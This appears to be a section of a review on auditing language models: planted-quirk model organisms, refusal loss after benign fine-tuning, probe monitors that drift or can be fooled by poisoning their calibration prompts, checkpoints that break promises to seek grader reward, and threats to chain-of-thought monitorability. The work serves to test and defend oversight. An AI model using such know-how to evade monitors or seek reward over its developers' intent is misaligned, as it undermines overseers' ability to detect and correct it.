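In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the recipe's influence while controlling for quirk strength. They trained 61 organisms from OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B with three quirks: the false baking facts, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in answers about military matters.

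Six of the seven recipes trained a finished model further with DPO, transcripts or documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, put the quirk into the normal post-training data. OLMo's preference data are public, so the researchers could change or add preference pairs (less than 2.5% of the total) and rerun the DPO stage. For Gemma, they ran OLMo's DPO stage on the released chat model.

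A low audit score could mean only that a recipe produced a weak quirk. Szablewski and colleagues therefore measured how often each model showed its quirk on 435 prompts that should trigger it, and adjusted the learning rate and number of training steps until each recipe's rate roughly matched that of integrated DPO. On 1,000 unrelated prompts, the models in the main results showed the quirk in at most 1% of answers. The researchers excluded the submarine models trained on documents because an investigator could recognize the OLMo versions from their ordinary answers alone.

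The matched models were still trained on very different amounts of data. Training the OLMo submarine model took 368 preference pairs when DPO used only quirk data, and 385,283 pairs, mostly unrelated to the quirk, in integrated training.

### Oracles and lenses

The audits used steering and three ways of turning internal states into words:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert those states into the oracle's own residual stream and ask, for instance, whether the text they came from is positive.
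- The logit lens passes an intermediate state straight through the model's output matrix and lists the words that score highest.
- The Jacobian lens, from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, first multiplies the state by a matrix that estimates its average effect on the final layer, at the same position and later ones:

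$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],\qquad t' \ge t$$

This correction matters because earlier layers may represent a word along a different direction from the last layer.

Szablewski and colleagues mostly applied these tools to the difference between an organism and the model it came from. For the oracle test, they collected these differences on 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk, then used a separate language model to guess the quirk from the oracle's descriptions of them.

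Oracle answers can mislead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from a state and base its answer on that text. The unrelated prompts guard against this because their text doesn't contain the quirk. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that the answers don't show how certain the oracle is, and cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

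### Scores by training method

The table gives logit-lens results for the OLMo models. "Shown" is the percentage of trigger prompts on which the quirk appeared. "Lens" is the average probability, as a percentage, that the lens assigned to quirk-related words at the best of three layers.

| Training method | Submarines, shown | Submarines, lens | Baking, shown | Baking, lens | Italian food, shown | Italian food, lens |
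|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5 | 3.4 | 30.6 | 0.20 | 11.5 | 2.4 |
| DPO, mixed data | 77.5 | 9.5 | 29.7 | 0.03 | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| DPO, quirk data only | 74.9 | 20.8 | 28.5 | 0.07 | 14.5 | 0.88 |
| Transcripts, mixed data | 76.6 | 16.2 | 29.0 | 0.01 | 9.2 | 0.10 |
| Transcripts, quirk data only | 75.2 | 68.7 | 30.6 | 0.04 | 11.3 | 0.09 |
| Documents, mixed data | – | – | 24.4 | 2.1 | 14.0 | 0.12 |
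| Documents, quirk data only | – | – | 23.4 | 2.4 | 11.5 | 0.04 |

The submarine models behave almost alike, yet their lens scores differ by a factor of 20. Many of the scores for the other two quirks may be noise. Szablewski and colleagues estimated a noise floor by applying each quirk's judge to models with other quirks, and logit-lens scores often fell below it. For example, the 2.4% score for integrated training on Italian food comes from the middle layer, where they found a signal above the floor only for submarines.

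Comparing transcript training with separate DPO comes closest to isolating the effect of the objective, because the transcripts are the preferred answers from the DPO pairs. We might expect DPO to leave a fainter trace, since both answers in a pair share a subject and the loss depends on the difference between them. The submarine scores fit this expectation, but the Italian food scores show the opposite, and the baking scores are close to zero for both methods. DPO also uses the rejected answers, and the two methods differ in learning rate and amount of training, so even the submarine result can't be credited to the loss alone.

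Integrated and separate DPO use the same loss, so the gap between 3.4 and 20.8 must come from the data and the course of training rather than the objective.

### Integrated training and distillation

Integrated training gave the most consistent result. Across the first 54 test models, it produced essentially the lowest or second-lowest audit scores with oracles and steering, for every quirk and in both architectures. Because integrated training is the recipe closest to ordinary post-training, this suggests that the standard recipes for building test models make audits look too successful.

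Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 students through knowledge distillation. A teacher of one architecture answered prompts, and a clean model of the other architecture learned to reproduce the answers. They again matched the strength of the quirk. The students were often harder to read than organisms made by the standard methods.

Distillation used the same next-token loss as transcript training, so that loss alone doesn't make a quirk easy to find. The data may explain the difference. Standard transcripts all demonstrate the quirk, but for distillation the researchers kept the teachers' answers even when the quirk was absent, and the baking teachers showed it on only about 30% of trigger prompts.

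Distillation did not always hide a quirk. Students scored high with the oracle when their teachers had no quirk training and only followed an instruction in the prompt. Some of these students also showed the quirk on unrelated prompts or revealed it in ordinary conversation, which could explain their scores.

### Rankings that did not carry over

Few other results were consistent across the experiments. The ranking of the recipes changed from one quirk to another. The rankings for OLMo and Gemma were similar in two of four comparisons and substantially different in the other two. Shuffling the training data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only on the baking quirk, which was hard to find either way.

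Mixing in unrelated data was less reliable than Minder and colleagues' results suggested. Even with equal amounts of quirk and unrelated data, oracle scores fell in four comparisons and rose in two. These comparisons matched quirk strength, which may explain part of the conflict, because in the earlier experiments more mixing sometimes also meant a weaker quirk.

When Szablewski and colleagues trained submarine models on fully synthetic data instead of rewritten examples from existing datasets, the quirk was harder to detect with every method.

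Nearly all the strong results required a reference model without the quirk, which an auditor of a newly released model may not have. For the submarine model that scored 68.7% with the lens, applying the lens to the model's own states at the same layer gave about 0.001%. The tools from the previous section did not help much. A sparse autoencoder applied to differences on unrelated prompts exceeded its noise floor in only one of twelve Gemma models.

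### Larger models and harmful quirks

The study's models have about one billion parameters and harmless quirks. Szablewski and colleagues say such models are probably too small for more sophisticated behaviour, such as deception. They also changed only the DPO stage, so quirks acquired in pretraining or reinforcement learning could look different inside the model. Reinforcement learning is a serious omission because it may preserve more of a model's circuits than supervised fine-tuning does.

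The warning against relying on one organism probably applies to larger models too, since examples in which the training recipe changes the result are enough to support it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found such examples in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They gave the model biases in medical reasoning, such as favouring low doses for Asian patients, and audited 163 versions. Organisms trained with DPO kept more of the original model's medical accuracy than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. The Jacobian lens revealed more about the racial bias in organisms with higher accuracy, but less about a gender bias in organisms that had kept more of their chat ability.

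Their model organisms also lacked the trace that Minder and colleagues had found, even without added chat data. The training set included cases without the trigger, where the model had to answer normally, and these may have had the same effect as ordinary text. Narrow fine-tuning at this size therefore doesn't always leave a readable trace.

The claim that realistic organisms are harder to audit is less certain. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the Lottery organisms, the logit lens worked better on the ones that had kept more general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). An organism can be realistic in how it was trained or in how well it still works, and these two kinds of realism may affect an audit differently.

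Some tools do find quirks in larger or more harmful test models. With Llama-3.3-70B, Karvonen and colleagues' oracle identified hidden instructions in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. Gurnee and colleagues' lens turned up the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model that tended to write malicious code. Detection is therefore possible, but neither result comes from a test that varied the training recipe at matched strength.

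### The case for model organisms

Many existing model organisms are damaged in ways unrelated to their quirk. The research team Arcadia Alignment reports in *Your model organisms might be fried* (2026) that most of those it tested had less coherent preferences and followed instructions less well. In one set of models trained on synthetic documents, 15.2% of answers mentioned fictional names from the training data, often in reply to unrelated questions.

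A reader replied to that note that the damage is a problem for testing whether an auditor can find a hidden goal, but less of one for studying how bad advice in one field spreads to other behaviour. Organisms also have a known right answer, which ordinary models lack. If a tool fails on an organism with an obvious trace, there is little reason to trust it on a model without one, so failures are more informative than successes.

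Better recipes can reduce the damage. Wang and colleagues moved the fine-tuned weights part of the way back towards the original ones:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{tuned}}$$

In one test model with an age bias, setting $q$ to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before. Medical accuracy and the naturalness of the model's written reasoning recovered as $q$ fell. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each auditing method on models made with several training recipes at matched strength, including integrated training where possible.

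Researchers also still build model organisms to answer questions that ordinary models can't settle. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses one to study whether a model internally represents that it is being tested without saying so. The researchers ask an activation oracle to choose between "evaluation" and "deployment", presenting the options in both orders, and compare the two logits. Forcing a choice avoids vague answers, but the method's accuracy would still need to be checked on organisms trained differently.

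## What a safety result for one variant says about another

After a developer tests a model, it and its customers may fine-tune the model many times. How reasonable it is to treat the original model's test results as evidence about each variant depends on the kind of claim being made.

| Kind of claim | Example | Assumption that carries it over | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural score | The model refuses 98% of harmful requests | The variant responds to such requests as its parent does | Further training, even on harmless data |
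| Mechanism | Refusal depends on these attention heads | The same heads still do the same job | New inputs to the heads, or another route around them |
| Monitor | A probe catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones | States still fall on the same side of the probe's threshold | A shift in scores, even if their order stays the same |
| Edit | Removing one direction stops a behaviour | Later layers still depend on that direction | A move to another direction, or relearning of the behaviour |

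One safety result can transfer between variants even when another does not. For example, the truthfulness direction worked in both Llama's base and instruct models, but the base model's refusal direction was of little use for controlling the instruct model.

### Refusal after harmless fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a later finding that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to weaken them most.

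Training on very little data can be enough to change how safe a model is. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of two instruct models on 100 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. They did the same with versions that had first received extra refusal training. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered unsafely.

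| Parent | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 6.2 | 75.4 | 7.3 | 63.6 |
| With 256 extra refusal examples | 0 | 85.7 | 0 | 72.4 |
| With 10,000 extra refusal examples | 0 | 59.6 | 0 | 67.5 |

Ranking the variants by their parents' scores gives the wrong order. All four models with extra refusal training started with a perfect score, but three of their variants were less safe than the variant of the ordinary instruct model. Refusal training adds a behaviour, and the table also shows how easily later training can remove it.

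This fine-tuning was fairly aggressive. It made five passes through the data, and Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA instead, Llama's rate of unsafe answers was 2.4% after training on 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000, so LoRA delays the loss of safety more than it prevents it.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, ran a much larger test. They fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, using LoRA and three random seeds. They also trained all the weights of two of the models, for a total of 138 variants. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

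Whether training weakened refusal depended heavily on the data. Across the seven main models, LoRA training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 variants. Training on school mathematics problems weakened it in only one model, OLMo-2-13B. All these variants learned by next-token prediction, so the objective cannot explain the difference.

Variants fine-tuned the same way except for the random seed differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A test of one fine-tuned copy is therefore imperfect evidence about another copy made from the same parent model and data.

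### What remains of the refusal mechanism

Both studies suggest that this kind of fine-tuning leaves the model able to represent harmfulness but changes how it uses that information. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten refusal examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after the 100-example training. Similarly, about 200 ordinary assistant examples made a base model follow misleading cues through heads it already had. A short round of training can apparently switch an existing route on or off.

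Guo and colleagues locate the change in the final layer. They copied the residual stream from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at the position where the reply begins. For each layer, they measured the margin by which the logits of refusal words exceeded those of compliance words. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the safe model's margin.

That result is nearly guaranteed, because only a normalization step and the output matrix come after the final layer. A state copied there largely determines the first word of the reply, wherever in the network the change arose. Cao and colleagues compared variants that lost refusal with variants that kept it, and found that they began to differ internally 30% to 69% of the way through the network, depending on the model. If fine-tuning alters the route that early, repairing only the last layer would leave the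 cause in place.

### Monitors that read internal states

A probe can monitor a model for safety with little extra compute because it reuses states that the model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) contrasts this with having a second language model process the full output. A developer typically trains the probe and sets its alarm threshold once. Fine-tuning the model then changes the states that the probe reads.

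Whether the monitor survives depends partly on where it reads. Cao and colleagues trained probes on the original chat models and applied them unchanged to the variants. They measured how far apart the probe's scores $s$ were for harmful and harmless requests, and divided the variant's value by the parent's:

$$d' = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{s}_{\text{harmless}}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{variant}}}{d'_{\text{parent}}}$$

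At the last token of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 variants. The probe missed at most 3% of harmful requests at that token, even though one variant of Ministral-8B complied with 92% of them.

The results were very different a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template, where the model is about to start its answer. Median retention there was 0.87 in variants that had kept refusal and 0.38 in those that had lost it. In the variants that had lost refusal, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. In a subset of runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention had already fallen to 0.50 after 25 steps, or 200 examples.

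The loss mask may explain why separation decays at the end of the template. Fine-tuning scores the prediction made there but not the one made at the end of the request, so some decay is normal. A probe for the length of the request, an unrelated property, also lost separation there, but its decline matched the drop in refusal less closely.

The test was easy because the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets and may have differed in style as well as harmfulness. Cao and colleagues found the same contrast with requests from new sources, although the probe was weaker on them to begin with.

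Other monitors are more fragile. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested four kinds of probe on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning and after quantization, which stores the weights with less precision. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and recall is the share of positive examples it detects. The table combines results from all the updates, and a large drop means an AUC loss of 0.05 or more.

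| What the probe detects | Median AUC before | Cases with a large drop | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
| Unsafe requests among safe lookalikes | 0.993 | 7.9% | −3.3 points |

The type of update affected probe performance more than the type of probe did. Large drops occurred in 1.9% of cases after quantization, 43% after LoRA, and 54% after LoRA on a quantized model. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information was usually still present, but along a different direction.

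AUC can also hide a failure, because it does not depend on the threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless requests are normally distributed and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so that 1% of them trigger an alarm. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and about 15% of harmless requests trigger an alarm. The AUC is unchanged because the scores of harmful requests rise by the same amount.

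Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in one of the public model updates they studied. No AUC in their 18 main comparisons moved by more than 0.006, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell to half or less in one.

The two kinds of failure need different repairs. Duan used unlabelled prompts to learn a map from the updated states back to the original ones, which restored adequate AUC in all 111 cases that needed it. But when Shire and Kim tried such maps, the false-alarm rate often stayed far from its target. Recalibrating the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target in their first nine comparisons.

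That repair depends on the stored prompts being trustworthy. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the new threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. An attacker who replaces ten of the prompts with harmful ones that score very high can push the threshold above the scores of nearly all harmful requests. When Shire and Kim tested this attack, the monitor caught at most 1.7% of harmful requests.

### Safety properties along one training run

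A developer's own checkpoints are also variants, and a safety result for one may not hold for a later one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies whether a model does what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its outputs in training. Ordinary tests cannot settle this, because a model that seeks reward behaves just like one that follows the developer's intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

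They therefore gave the model conflicting beliefs:

1. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
2. They trained a second copy on documents implying the reverse.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise, and compared how often each broke it.

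In an early checkpoint of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3, the two copies broke the promise in 40% and 24% of cases. In a late checkpoint, they broke it in 87% and 9% of cases. The gap due to beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 points, so a reassuring result from the early checkpoint would have been wrong for the late one.

The run included no safety training, so the figures don't describe the released o3. Both sets of documents also made the early checkpoint break its promise less often than before. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose on average, but the strength of the trend varied. Højmark and colleagues found that beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 86 points in a variant of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat for reward, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

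Training can also change chain-of-thought monitorability, meaning how much a model's written reasoning reveals about what it is doing. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities that could undermine it: solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second.

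OpenAI's earlier *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. Both results can be true, because the earlier work measured how well monitors performed, while the later work measured abilities that a model may have but not use. Wang, Low and colleagues call their measures imperfect proxies but still expect models to become harder to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that reinforcement learning can improve monitorability in its early stages, but only with suitable training data.

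### Rules for modified models

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it trained the model. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model might count as the provider of a new one. In guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) limits this to modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

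If the modifier can't know or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ for others. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines on scope to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the Commission first published them. This may be a mistake, but companies near the threshold should check for a newer version.

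Few safety-relevant modifications come anywhere near a third. The Commission notes that training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data. When the size of the model stays the same, the ratio depends only on the data:

$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}} \approx \frac{D_{\text{modification}}}{D_{\text{original}}}$$

Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so the threshold would be about 6 trillion. If an Alpaca example has 200 tokens, five passes through 100 examples use 100,000 tokens, one 60-millionth of the threshold. That training still raised Qwen's unsafe answers from 7% to 64%. The 200 examples that activated a cue-following circuit in Llama are also far below the threshold. Even Dream's conversion from Qwen into a diffusion model used about 3% of the original amount of data, well below the threshold.

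The criterion is meant to decide who carries a provider's duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet it and describes it as primarily forward-looking. A rule that covered every fine-tuned model would impose paperwork on many small companies. But compute is a poor indicator of whether the parent's safety results still apply, so falling below the threshold is weak evidence that they do.

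The rules are stricter for the original provider. The Commission treats all later training by that provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, and providers of models with systemic risk must assess those risks continuously. If the original provider ran the same 100-example fine-tune, that assessment would have to cover it, whereas a customer who ran it would not normally become a provider. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach their duties up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

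### Retesting a variant

A sensible retest starts with what users would notice and ends with the most specialized checks:

1. Test behaviour. Run the parent's tests for harmful compliance and over-refusal on the variant, in the prompt format that users will have. If refusal has weakened, a few refusal examples may restore it, but the result is a new variant and needs the same tests.
2. Test each monitor at its actual threshold. Labelled harmful prompts show how many the monitor now misses, and trusted harmless prompts show how many false alarms it raises. The harmful prompts should cover every category of concern. Shire and Kim built updates that reduced detection of a single category while both of their checks without new labels stayed silent.
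3. Test the circuit, if the safety case relies on one. Repeat the knockout or patching experiment on the variant, with random components of the same size as a control. If the safety case relies on an edit, apply the edit to the variant and measure the behaviour again.

A good result in the first step doesn't make the second unnecessary, because a monitor's threshold can drift while refusal stays intact.

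The number of prompts limits what a clean result can show. If a monitor misses a fraction $p$ of harmful requests, the chance that it misses none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After 100 independent trials without a miss, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate, $p$, is about 3%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 trials without a miss, and lowering it to 0.1% takes nearly 3,000. A hundred rewordings of one request don't count as 100 independent trials, and the bound applies only to the kinds of request in the test.

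Fully evaluating every variant would be expensive, and much of the work would only confirm what the developer already knew. Quantization did not make a probe unusable in any of Duan's 840 cases, which supports using spot checks after quantization. Most of the models that Cao and colleagues trained on mathematics or medical questions still refused harmful requests, and the researchers' harmfulness probe worked in every variant when applied at the end of the request.

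Developers can also focus on the most likely failures. Duan trained a predictor on information available before retesting, such as the type of update and the probe's original accuracy. When only 30% of cases could be retested, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the large accuracy drops than simpler selection methods did. But for a model absent from its training data, it ranked cases only slightly better than a table of past averages did.

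Small tests are often enough to catch large failures. If a monitor misses 39% of harmful requests, as the median probe at the end of the chat template does, it has a 0.7% chance of catching all ten in a test of ten independent harmful requests. A developer with many variants could give each a short test, then run the 300 or more prompts needed for strong assurance only on those that pass and will be used.
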